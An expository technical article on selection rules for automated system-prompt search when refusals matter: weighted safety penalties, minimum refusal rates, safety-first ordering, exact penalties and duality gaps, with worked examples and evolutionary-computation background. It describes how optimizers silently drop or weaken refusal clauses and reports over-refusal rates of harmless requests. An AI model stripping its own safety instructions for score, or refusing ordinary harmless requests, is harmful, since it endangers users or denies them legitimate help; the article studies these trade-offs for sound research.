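# Weighted safety penalties, minimum refusal rates and safety-first ordering in prompt search

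## How refusal scores enter prompt search

In prompt search, a program drafts many versions of a language model's instructions, tests each one and keeps the best, while the model's weights stay fixed. The instructions usually sit in the system prompt, which is text that an operator places before the user's messages. They tell the model what its job is, which tools it may call, how to format an answer and which requests to refuse. For many commercial models, this text is most of what an outside developer can change, because the company that runs the model doesn't release the weights. Small changes of wording can have large effects that are hard to predict, so researchers have automated the search.

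Choosing the best version of a prompt is harder when the prompt also governs refusals. One version may solve more customer-service tickets but also tell more people how to make a poison. A program that measures both task performance and safety needs a rule for combining them. It can subtract a penalty for unsafe answers from the task score. It can discard every version that refuses too few harmful requests and pick the one with the highest task score from the rest. Or it can rank versions by safety and use the task score only to break ties. Each of these rules can pick a different prompt from the same test results.

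### The search loop

A prompt search program tests different versions of a prompt, called candidates. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the typical program in four steps: start with one or more candidates, measure how well each performs, select some and turn them into new candidates, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the scores level off.

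Early programs carried out those steps in different ways. APE asked a model to guess the instruction behind a set of example inputs and outputs, OPRO gave a model past prompts with their scores and asked for another, and ProTeGi had a model criticise a prompt's failures and then rewrite the prompt. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that all of these programs look for the highest average score and enforce no separate limit on anything else.

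GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a current program in the same line. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, have the operator supply a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a scoring function and a budget, which they count in runs of the model. The program splits the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set and scores the starting prompt on the validation set. Then it repeats this round:

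1. Pick a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the model under that parent on a small batch of feedback tasks. Record the inputs, the reasoning, the outputs, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give those records to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the model under the new prompt on the same small batch, and discard the new prompt if the average score has not improved.
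5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

Step 4 can be stricter. SkillOpt, which *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares with GEPA, makes small additions, deletions and replacements in a text of instructions, and keeps an edit only if the score on held-out tasks beats the best so far. When an agent edits its own instructions this way, the test is called an acceptance gate. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA uses most of its runs for validation, in step 5, so testing every candidate for safety as well adds runs to the part of the loop that already uses the most.

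### What a search on task scores can lose

Suppose the starting prompt contains a sentence telling the model to refuse requests for malware, and the rewriting model leaves it out. If the batch in step 4 contains no such request, losing this refusal instruction does not affect the average score. If the sentence had also made the model too cautious on a few ordinary programming tasks in that batch, the score goes up and the program keeps the shorter prompt.

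*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests this on a benchmark in which a model labels the sentiment of short film reviews. The prompt includes a seven-clause "contract" covering safety text, tool descriptions, the output format and a business rule. Under the business rule, the model must escalate any snippet that mentions "film" or "movie". The rule applied to 26% of the examples, and obeying it lowered the score because the search measured only accuracy. The same optimizer ran under four conditions: with the contract locked, with it editable section by section, with it editable as part of a single block of text, and with it editable section by section but with an instruction not to edit it.

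All three editable versions beat the frozen one by about 10 points on accuracy but lost to it by about 17 points on a score that also counted the contract. The two scores use different metrics on different data, so the finding is the reversal in order, and the sizes of the gaps are only rough. Writing "do not edit" in the prompt did not protect the rule, which lowered the score used in the search. The other kinds of clause, including safety text, did not lower that score and came through every run unchanged. This evidence suggests that a refusal clause is at risk to the extent that it makes the model refuse tasks that count toward the search score.

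*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) finds that safeguards also disappear by chance when deleting them makes almost no difference to the score. Rewriting can also remove most of a text at once. In a case study in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model that had to rewrite its accumulated notes in full at every step cut them from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1, below the 63.7 that the model achieved with no notes. A search that rejects children with lower scores would have rejected that rewrite, but it would have no basis for rejecting a summary that kept the task advice and lost the safety advice.

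Freezing the safety text during prompt search does not guarantee that the model will keep following it. In Acharya and colleagues' frozen condition, every candidate prompt contained the business rule word for word, yet the model obeyed it only 66.8% of the time with the optimized prompt, compared with 96.5% with the starting prompt. Edits elsewhere in the prompt had weakened the rule's effect. Preserving a refusal therefore requires testing for it, even when the text is frozen.

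### Three measurements on three sets of requests

The rest of the discussion needs three numbers for each candidate $p$:

- the task score $T(p)$, the share of ordinary tasks that the model does correctly under $p$;
- the refusal rate $R(p)$, the share of harmful test requests that the model refuses under $p$, where higher is safer;
- over-refusal $O(p)$, the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses under $p$.

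All three run from 0 to 1, and each needs its own inputs. For this reason, *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate workload for the objective and for every constraint. Its method is Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization, which shares its initials with an earlier cost-aware method. HarmBench is a common source of harmful requests. XSTest and OR-Bench supply harmless requests that look alarming, like "how do I kill this process?"

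Refusals of harmless requests need their own measurement because scores on ordinary tasks don't always reveal them. A prompt that causes too many refusals sometimes lowers those scores, but if the tasks are arithmetic problems, a chatbot can score very well and still refuse innocent questions about medication. In an experiment by Dong and colleagues that used school mathematics as the ordinary tasks, a chatbot with the starting prompt solved 93% of the problems and failed on only 0.8% of the harmful requests, but it refused 17.2% of the harmless ones.

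There is a more general reason to expect this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, while keeping the requests the same. They borrowed their analysis from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. Write $H$ for the refusal rate on harmful requests and $F$ for the refusal rate on harmless ones, and let $z$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

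$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A high $d'$ means that the model tells harmful from harmless well. A low $c$ means that it refuses readily, whatever the request.

The type of system prompt had a clear effect on $c$ and a small one on $d'$, accounting for about 29% of the variation in $c$ and 8% in $d'$ that remained after setting aside differences between models and clarity levels. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average $c$ of 0.302, and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.553, with the difference in the same direction in all 13 models. The three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open models, which were tested on 850. If $d'$ is held at 2.4, which is in the range of the observed averages, moving $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and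 refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

A search that rewards refusals without penalizing over-refusal will probably find prompts that make the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, because system prompts mostly change how often a model refuses overall. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) similarly reports that adding a single safety prompt made all three tested models safer but had mixed effects on legitimate requests.

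The definition of a refusal also needs to be settled before the search starts. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted replies into six kinds, including clarifying questions and limited safe help, and counted only outright refusals as refusals. They note that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal. Changing the definition can change $R(p)$ and $O(p)$ even if the model's replies stay the same.

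### The three rules as formulas

A weighted penalty subtracts a safety cost from the task score. With the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse as the cost, the program returns the candidate with the largest value of

$$T(p) - \lambda\,[1 - R(p)].$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much task score a prompt must gain to offset each unit of safety it loses. At $\lambda = 1$, a prompt must gain one point of task score for each point of refusal rate it loses.

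A minimum refusal rate, $\tau$, works as a cut-off:

$$\max_p \; T(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p) \ge \tau.$$

A candidate is feasible if it meets every limit, and the search ranks feasible candidates by task score alone. Studies that count failures state the same limit as a maximum. Jawad and colleagues search for prompts that turn a general-purpose model into a filter for attacks. They maximise the share of harmless messages that get through while keeping the share of missed attacks at or below a limit $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0.05$ is equivalent to $\tau = 0.95$.

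Safety-first ordering, which mathematicians call lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, places $p$ above $q$ if

$$R(p) > R(q), \quad \text{or} \quad R(p) = R(q) \ \text{and} \ T(p) > T(q).$$

It has no weight and no limit to set.

A prompt search can also penalize over-refusal or set a limit on it. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which also optimizes prompts for filters, sets a limit only on over-refusal. Its search maximizes balanced accuracy, the average of the filter's accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases, and accepts false alarms on at most 1% of negative cases.

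Four invented candidates are enough to pull the rules apart. The minimum refusal rate is 0.95 and the penalty weight is 1.

| Candidate | Task score | Refusal rate | Weighted score | Feasible? | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | no | |
| P2 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.70 | yes | minimum refusal rate |
| P3 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.71 | yes | weighted penalty |
| P4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | yes | safety-first ordering |

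P1 has the highest task score but loses under all three rules. The weighted penalty picks P3 by one point (0.71 against 0.70), and safety-first ordering gives up 52 points of task score to raise the refusal rate from 0.99 to 1.00. The next section explains how the form of each rule leads to these results. A program can only estimate these refusal rates, and on a test set of 100 harmful requests, P2 and P3 differ by just three answers.

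### Choosing parents and choosing the winner

The loop picks parents in every round and one prompt to return at the end. These choices serve different purposes because a parent is only used to generate new prompts and doesn't have to be deployed.

GEPA chooses parent prompts by their scores on individual validation tasks, but chooses the final prompt by average score alone. To find parents, it records the best score any candidate has achieved on each task and excludes candidates that don't match the best score on any task. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), it then removes redundant candidates from the draw, while keeping them in the pool, and samples each remaining candidate in proportion to the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore become a parent because it did well on a few tasks where the others failed.

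Agrawal and colleagues varied the parent rule while keeping the rest of the program fixed. Across four benchmarks with a small open model, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always using the current best candidate as the parent and 5.11 for keeping a short list of the best candidates. In the run they illustrate, the search that used only the best candidate found one improvement, then used up its budget on failed attempts to refine it. The benchmarks measured task performance and included no safety test, but the mechanism does not depend on what the score measures.

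Of the four candidates, P1 may be the best parent, even though a minimum refusal rate of 0.95 rules it out as a final prompt. It does 90% of the tasks and might need only a well-placed sentence about refusals. A program that also applies the minimum to parents discards P1, and early in a search it may discard every candidate, leaving none to rewrite. Safety-first ordering would instead start each round from P4, which fails four tasks in five. A rewrite that restored most of the lost ability would still rank below P4 if the model failed to refuse one more harmful request.

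A weighted score makes it easier for a prompt with a low refusal rate to become a parent. Dong and colleagues draw parents with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma J}$, where $J$ is a weighted score and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scorers. With the weighted scores in the table and $\gamma = 10$, the first draw would pick P3 about 36% of the time, P1 and P2 about 32% each, and P4 about 0.2%, so P1 could still be a parent. Using the same score for the final choice is riskier, because P1 came within one point of winning with a refusal rate of 0.80.

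Jawad and colleagues compare two ways of enforcing a limit on missed attacks. CPS runs an ordinary optimizer such as GEPA to produce 20 prompts and applies the limit only afterwards, so it can easily end up with no passing prompt, as happened in four of twelve settings. CRISP applies the limit during the search. Where possible, each round rewrites two prompts: the passing prompt that lets the most harmless messages through, which it tries to make more permissive, and the failing prompt that misses the fewest attacks, which it tries to make stricter. CRISP then selects the passing prompt that lets the highest share of harmless messages through. It found a passing prompt in all twelve settings, though this may be partly because it could test up to 41 prompts, compared with 20 for CPS.

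## What theory says each selection rule can choose

With a penalty weight of 1, the weighted penalty selected P3 from the four invented candidates. Other weights select other prompts, and one of the four never wins at any weight. The formula $T(p) - \lambda[1 - R(p)]$ equals $T(p) + \lambda R(p)$ minus $\lambda$. Every candidate loses the same $\lambda$, so the simpler formula $T(p) + \lambda R(p)$ gives the same ranking. The four scores are then

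$$\begin{aligned} \text{P1}&: \; 0.90 + 0.80\lambda \\ \text{P2}&: \; 0.74 + 0.96\lambda \\ \text{P3}&: \; 0.72 + 0.99\lambda \\ \text{P4}&: \; 0.20 + 1.00\lambda \end{aligned}$$

With no weight on safety, P1 wins because it has the highest task score. P3 ties with P1 at $\lambda = 0.18/0.19 \approx 0.947$, where its 19-point lead in refusal rate, weighted by $\lambda$, offsets its 18-point deficit in task score. P4 ties with P3 at $\lambda = 0.52/0.01 = 52$ and wins at any higher weight.

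P2 doesn't win at any value of $\lambda$, because it beats P1 only when $\lambda$ is above 1 and beats P3 only when $\lambda$ is below 0.667. Trying more weights therefore won't select P2, even though it has the highest task score of any candidate that refuses at least 95% of the harmful requests. The effect of changing $\lambda$ is also uneven. Raising it from 0.94 to 0.95 increases the winner's refusal rate from 0.80 to 0.99, while raising it from 1 to 50 doesn't change the winner.

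### Candidates that no weight can reach

The reason is visible on a plot of the candidates with refusal rate on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis. For a given $\lambda$, points with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line with slope $-\lambda$, and higher lines have higher weighted scores. At a refusal rate of 0.96, the line segment joining P1 and P3 is at a task score of 0.748, just above P2 at 0.74. So for every $\lambda$, P1 or P3 has a higher weighted score than P2.

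Weighted sums can only select points on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes software for choosing between competing objectives, gives the standard terms. A candidate is nondominated if no other candidate is at least as good on every score and better on one. A nondominated candidate is *supported* if some set of positive weights selects it, and *unsupported* if none does. P2 is narrowly unsupported. If it got one more task in a hundred correct, its task score would be 0.75 and it would win for every $\lambda$ between 0.9375 and 1.

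Weights can reach every nondominated result if the attainable results form a convex set, which roughly means that the frontier never curves inward. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the formal theorem. There is no reason to expect a list of prompts to meet this condition, because there may be no intermediate prompt between two texts. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, shows that if the frontier curves inward along its whole length, weights reach only its two ends. Tuning $\lambda$ would then switch the search directly from its most permissive prompt to its most cautious one.

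For error rates, the amount a search can lose this way is bounded. If a candidate has a task error rate $a$ and a failure rate $b$ on harmful requests, both above zero, weighting the two errors by $1/a$ and $1/b$ gives it a weighted error of 2. The candidate with the lowest weighted error therefore scores at most 2, so neither of its error rates can be more than double the first candidate's. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version for any number of objectives. Doubling may still be too much, since it would turn a 4% failure rate into 8%, and the operator would need to know which weights to use.

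Bazgan and colleagues prove that when scores are to be maximised, supported solutions (those that some weighted sum can select) can't in general guarantee a good approximation on more than one score at a time. Suppose three prompts have task scores and refusal rates of (1.00, 0.10), (0.10, 1.00) and (0.54, 0.54). No weight selects the balanced prompt, and each of the other two scores only 0.10 on one of the two measures.

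### Charging only for the shortfall

Writing the minimum refusal rate into the formula, as $T(p) + \lambda[R(p) - \tau]$, does not change the ranking while $\lambda$ stays fixed. The extra term, $-\lambda\tau$, is the same for every candidate, so a minimum of 0.95 gives the same ranking as a minimum of 0.50. Dong and colleagues rank candidates with a formula of this kind, subtracting $\lambda_i[C_i(p) - \tau_i]$ for each cost $C_i$ and its limit $\tau_i$. Their limits do not affect the order of candidates within a round, but they matter because the program raises and lowers the multipliers between rounds.

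A shortfall penalty does use the limit, because it charges a candidate only for the amount by which it misses:

$$T(p) - \lambda \max\{0,\; \tau - R(p)\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, P2, P3 and P4 incur no penalty, and P1 is penalized for a shortfall of 0.15. The rule therefore selects P2 when $0.74 > 0.90 - 0.15\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.07. It still selects P2 at every higher weight, whereas an ordinary weighted penalty would eventually select P4. The weighted sum $T(p) + \lambda \min\{R(p), \tau\}$, in which raising the refusal rate above $\tau$ adds nothing to the score, gives the same ranking.

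Mathematicians call a penalty exact if every sufficiently large finite weight makes the solution of the constrained problem a solution of the penalised one as well. For a finite list of prompts the proof is short. Let $p^*$ be the feasible candidate with the highest task score. An infeasible candidate $q$ loses to $p^*$ when

$$\lambda > \frac{T(q) - T(p^*)}{\tau - R(q)}.$$

The denominator is positive for every infeasible candidate, so each candidate's threshold is finite. Any weight above the largest threshold selects $p^*$ or a feasible candidate tied with it.

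The next round may raise the threshold. Suppose the search finds P5, with a task score of 0.84 and a refusal rate of 0.94. P5 misses the limit by 0.01 and beats P2's task score by 0.10, so $\lambda$ must now exceed $0.10/0.01 = 10$. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) notes that the threshold isn't known in practice, and its method solves a series of problems with rising weights. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes penalty coefficients as hard to set because the right values depend on the problem. If a test runs each of $n$ harmful requests once and $\tau n$ is a whole number, the smallest possible shortfall is $1/n$. Task scores differ by at most 1, so the threshold can't exceed $n$, and any weight above $n$ is enough.

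For convex problems, *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives a sharper rule, which is to set the penalty weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which relaxing a limit would improve the objective. That rule would mislead an operator here. The multiplier for the original four candidates is 0.947, the weight at which P1 and P3 tie, but at $\lambda = 1$ the shortfall penalty still selects P1, by 0.75 to 0.74. The threshold rises to 1.07 because P2 lies below the line.

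The sharp corner in the formula, where the penalty begins, also matters because a smooth penalty is not exact in general (*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, 2018). Suppose an operator could adjust a prompt continuously and gain $s$ units of task score for each unit of refusal rate given up near the limit. Under a squared penalty, the best shortfall $v$ maximises $sv - \lambda v^2$, so $v = s/(2\lambda)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. Under the plain shortfall penalty, the best shortfall maximises $(s - \lambda)v$, so it is zero as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds $s$. On a finite list of prompts, a squared penalty still works if the weight is large enough, but excluding P5 would take a weight above 1,000 instead of 10.

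A program must calculate the shortfall from the candidate's overall refusal rate. Suppose it instead scores each reply as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, penalizes each reply for falling short of 0.95, and then averages the penalties. Each refusal gets a penalty of 0 and each failure gets 0.95, so the average is $0.95[1 - R(p)]$. This is an ordinary weighted penalty, which cannot select P2.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. They show that a single reward, added up action by action, can reproduce a ranking of all possible policies (rules for choosing actions) based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, no such reward can represent the rule "maximise the second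 score once the first reaches a limit".

### Safety-first ordering as a very large weight

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can't express safety-first ordering either, again apart from degenerate cases. On a finite test, however, a large enough weight $\lambda$ reproduces it exactly. If the test has $n$ harmful requests, the program runs each one once, and task scores lie between 0 and 1, then refusal rates are multiples of $1/n$ and any $\lambda > n$ is large enough.

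If $R(p) > R(q)$, the refusal rates differ by at least $1/n$, so

$$\lambda[R(p) - R(q)] \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{n} \;>\; 1 \;\ge\; T(q) - T(p).$$

Rearranging gives $T(p) + \lambda R(p) > T(q) + \lambda R(q)$, so the safer candidate ranks higher regardless of their task scores. If $R(p) = R(q)$, the safety terms cancel and the candidate with the higher task score ranks higher. The weighted sum therefore gives the same ranking as safety-first ordering.

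With 100 harmful requests, any weight above 100 is therefore large enough for every possible list. A particular list may need less, which is why P4 became the top choice at 52 in the example. The guarantee also depends on how the program scores the test. Running every request five times reduces the smallest step to $1/(5n)$ and raises the bound to $5n$. If a judge model grades replies on a continuous scale, there is no smallest step, so no weight can be guaranteed in advance.

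This fits with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers every policy, including those that choose actions at random. Two such policies can be arbitrarily close in safety, so for any fixed weight, some pair will differ too little in safety to outweigh their difference in the other reward.

### The price of strict ordering, and two repairs

Strict ordering selects P4 despite its very low task score, because the task score affects the choice only when candidates tie on safety. Ties for the best safety score may be rare on a long test. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) describes ordered criteria as most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and one wants to choose among them using another criterion.

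Gábor and colleagues produce ties by ignoring any amount of the first criterion above a critical level. In their example, a hungry donkey stands between two plates of food, and either plate may be stolen while it eats from the other. Their rule compares plans first by the amount eaten, up to the amount needed to stay alive, and then by the number of plates stolen. Applied to prompts, the first comparison uses $\min\{R(p), 0.95\}$. P2, P3 and P4 tie at 0.95, ahead of P1 at 0.80, and P2 wins on task score. When at least one candidate is feasible, this thresholded ordering picks the same winner as a minimum refusal rate. When none is, it ranks the candidates by refusal rate, which still gives the search a direction. *gTLO* (2022) describes methods of this kind as a response to the limits of linear weights.

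In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) instead keep every option whose first score is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best available, then choose the one with the highest second score. The best refusal rate among the four candidates is 1.00, so a tolerance of 0.05 keeps P2, P3 and P4. The rule then selects P2, which has the highest second score of the three.

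Together, the rules reach the following candidates:

| Rule | Setting | P1 wins | P2 wins | P3 wins | P4 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | $\lambda$ | below 0.947 | never | 0.947 to 52 | above 52 |
| Shortfall penalty, limit 0.95 | $\lambda$ | below 1.07 | above 1.07 | never | never |
| Minimum refusal rate | $\tau$ | 0.80 or less | above 0.80, up to 0.96 | above 0.96, up to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
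| Safety-first with tolerance | $\delta$ | 0.20 or more | 0.04 to just under 0.20 | 0.01 to just under 0.04 | below 0.01 |

A tolerance and a minimum can pick the same prompt, but when the pool changes, the tolerance's cutoff moves with the safest prompt's score and the minimum stays fixed. Skalse and colleagues recommend lexicographic methods when one wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. If the safest prompt scores 0.90, a minimum of 0.95 rejects every prompt, while a tolerance of 0.05 accepts any prompt scoring at least 0.85. The tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

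A tolerance also lets candidates that nobody would deploy affect which prompt wins. Suppose P5 (task score 0.84, refusal rate 0.94) is back in the pool with P4, which, unlike P2 and P5, refuses nearly everything. The cut-off is then 0.95 and P2 wins. Without P4, the best refusal rate drops to 0.99 and the cut-off to 0.94, so P5 wins.

Applying the tolerance to pairs of candidates is worse, because it can produce a cycle. P5 beats P2 and P2 beats P4 on task score, because each pair is within 0.05 on safety, but P4 beats P5 on safety because they are 0.06 apart. A program that makes these comparisons one at a time could return any of the three, depending on the order. If a program compares each edit with the current prompt and allows a drop of 0.05, four accepted edits can lower the refusal rate from 1.00 to 0.80. Similarly, for an agent making a series of decisions, Skalse and colleagues prove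 that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is ten times the tolerance.

Their experiments include a case much like P4. In a simulated grid with unsafe squares, one of their safety-first algorithms was the safest tested but earned no reward. Safety-first learning doesn't always have this result. Two others, LA2C and LPPO, were about as safe there as two of the algorithms with explicit limits and earned more reward. Researchers in evolutionary computation have developed methods closely related to these repairs, including Deb's feasibility rules and the epsilon comparison.

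### Mixtures of prompts and the duality gap

Lagrangian methods, which adjust $\lambda$ during the search, solve a slightly different problem from the one the operator set. They look for the weight that makes the best penalised score as small as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_p \; \{T(p) + \lambda[R(p) - \tau]\}.$$

With the four original candidates and $\tau = 0.95$, the inner maximum falls along P1's line, $0.90 - 0.15\lambda$, then rises along P3's line, $0.72 + 0.04\lambda$. Its minimum is 0.758, where the two lines cross at $\lambda = 0.947$. The best single feasible prompt, P2, has a task score of 0.74. The difference, 0.018, is called the duality gap.

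No single prompt in the pool achieves 0.758 within the limit, but a mixture does. Send each conversation to P3 with probability 15/19 and to P1 otherwise. The average refusal rate is

$$\tfrac{15}{19}(0.99) + \tfrac{4}{19}(0.80) = 0.95,$$

and the average task score is $\tfrac{15}{19}(0.72) + \tfrac{4}{19}(0.90) \approx 0.758$. On the plot, the mixture is the point on the line between P1 and P3 directly above a refusal rate of 0.95. Mixing fills in the dent in the frontier, so the gap disappears.

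The mixture is acceptable if the 95% minimum is meant to limit the total number of harmful answers, and it scores 1.8 points higher than P2 on ordinary tasks. It is not acceptable if the minimum is meant to protect every conversation, because about one conversation in five uses P1, which answers 20% of harmful requests. If harmful requests are spread evenly across conversations, the P1 conversations produce 84% of the harmful answers. An attacker can also seek out P1 by opening new conversations, and ten of them give about a 91% chance of getting it at least once.

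An operator who deploys just one prompt can't use the mixture. As $\lambda$ rises and falls around 0.947, the search alternates between P1 and P3, and the prompt it returns depends on where it stops. The same problem comes up in training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies methods that train a language model to be helpful subject to limits on harm. The paper notes that the problem is convex only over all possible distributions of replies, and that standard methods guarantee good results only for the average over training steps, while a company deploys the model from the last step. It also shows, in a simple example, that the updates can spiral away from the solution even though it exists.

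Li and colleagues add a correction based on a prediction of the next update, and prove that the last step then converges to the solution, or close to it for a model with a limited set of parameters. A correction like this could stop the swings in $\lambda$, but it couldn't lead to P2 being chosen, because P2 is still 0.008 behind at $\lambda = 0.947$, where P1 and P3 tie.

Dong and colleagues' convergence analysis depends on similar assumptions. They represent prompts as points in a convex space, assume that the task score is concave there with no duality gap, and bound the error for a weighted average of the points the search visits. But nobody can average two system prompts into a third with intermediate behaviour. Their program instead returns the single prompt with the highest penalised score under the final multipliers, and the paper reports separately whether that prompt met every limit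 on the evaluation set.

However, the gap depends on which prompts are in the pool, and a prompt search keeps adding new ones. A rewrite of P3 that raised its task score to 0.76 and lowered its refusal rate to 0.96 would lie above the line, and some weights would select it. Theory does not guarantee that the rewriting model will find such a prompt.

### Units and exchange rates

A penalty weight has meaning only relative to the two scales it connects. If a program reports task scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, $\lambda$ must be 100 times larger to give the same ranking. That mistake is easy to spot, but a change in the test set can have the same effect unnoticed. If the operator doubles the size of the test by adding 100 harmful requests so blatant that all four candidates refuse them, P1's refusal rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and P3's from 0.99 to 0.995. At $\lambda = 1$, P1 now wins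 by 0.80 to 0.715, although no candidate has changed its behaviour. The operator would have to double $\lambda$ to restore the old trade-off.

Automatic rescaling causes a similar problem. Some programs rescale task scores and refusal rates so that the worst candidate in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1 on each measure, then weight the two measures equally. In the pool of four, task scores span 0.70 and refusal rates span 0.20, so equal weights amount to $\lambda = 0.70/0.20 = 3.5$, and P3 wins. Without P4, the ranges are 0.18 and 0.19, the effective weight falls to 0.947, and P1 and P3 tie.

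The other rules depend less on how the scores are scaled. A minimum refusal rate picks the same winner under any rescaling of the task score that keeps the candidates in the same order, but making the test easier can still let a failing prompt pass. With 300 blatant requests added to the original 100, P1 reaches a refusal rate of exactly 0.95 and passes. Strict safety-first ordering uses only the order of the candidates on each score, so it isn't affected by stretching the scales or adding requests that every candidate refuses.

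The rules choose differently because they differ on when better task performance can make up for lower safety. A weighted penalty gives safety the same weight at every level, so a drop from 1.00 to 0.99 lowers the score as much as a drop from 0.80 to 0.79. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls such a rule "fully compensatory", because an improvement in one criterion can always make up for a loss in another. Under strict safety-first ordering, no gain in task performance can make up for any loss of safety. A minimum refusal rate rules out prompts below the limit but ignores differences in safety above it, which is why it prefers P2 to P3, accepting three more harmful answers per hundred requests for two more correct tasks per hundred.

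People who ask for one of these rules may get another. In *ParetoChat*'s trials on a delivery company's courier schedules, a language model turned a user's requests into optimizer settings. When the user asked for the minimum delivery delay, the model at first chose weighted sums, which still let the other goals count. It gave delivery delay strict priority only after the user explicitly asked for lexicographic optimization.

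An operator can also combine a limit with a weight. The same paper describes a standard method that sets limits on all objectives but one and adds a very small weight on the others to break ties in favour of candidates that do better on them. A larger weight would also reward safety above the limit. Among candidates with a refusal rate of at least 0.95, maximising $T(p) + \rho R(p)$ selects P2 when $\rho$ is below 0.667 and P3 when $\rho$ is between 0.667 and 52. P1 is excluded at every value of $\rho$.

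## Evidence from constrained evolutionary computation

The earlier examples chose from a finished list that included some safe prompts. Early in a search there may be none. Suppose the minimum refusal rate is 0.95 and the pool holds only two candidates:

| Candidate | Task score | Refusal rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Q2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

If every prompt falls below the minimum, a program that rejects such prompts has none left to rewrite. A program that ranks the safer prompt first continues from Q2, and one that puts a small weight on safety continues from Q1. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied this situation since the late 1980s, mostly on problems where a candidate is a list of numbers.

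### Why evolutionary search met the problem first

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, picks the better ones as parents and alters them to make the next generation. A genetic algorithm, the best-known kind, does this by combining two parents (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). The algorithm needs only the scores, not gradients, which would show how to change each number to improve the result. Prompt search has the same parts, except that a language model writes the changes.

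*Constraint-Handling* (2013), a set of lecture slides, describes evolutionary algorithms as unconstrained search techniques, so users have to build any limits into the scoring or into the way the algorithm makes children. Engineers needed such limits from the start. In one standard test problem, the algorithm chooses four dimensions of a welded beam to minimize its cost. Five limits on such things as stress, bending and buckling keep it from choosing a cheaper beam that would break.

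### Rejection and penalties

The crudest method is the "death penalty", which discards every candidate that breaks a limit. Takahama and Sakai (2005), in *Constrained Optimization by Applying the α Constrained Method to the Nonlinear Simplex*, point out that it must start from feasible candidates, which are hard to find when few exist. Evolution strategies, a branch of the field that works with real numbers, traditionally handled this in two stages. They first minimised the violation alone to find feasible candidates, then optimised the objective and rejected any child that broke a limit.

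Penalty methods keep the failing candidates but lower their scores. For prompts, this gives the shortfall penalty from the previous section, $T(p) - \lambda_t \, v(p)$, where $v(p)$ is the shortfall and $\lambda_t$ is the weight in round $t$. The methods differ in how they set $\lambda_t$:

- A static penalty keeps the weight fixed. Some versions use several fixed weights, with a higher one for larger violations.
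- A dynamic penalty raises the weight on a schedule, for example $\lambda_t = t$. Early rounds can explore unsafe prompts and later ones can't afford to.
- An adaptive penalty changes the weight in response to the search. It might double the weight after each round that produces no feasible candidate and halve it once most candidates are feasible.

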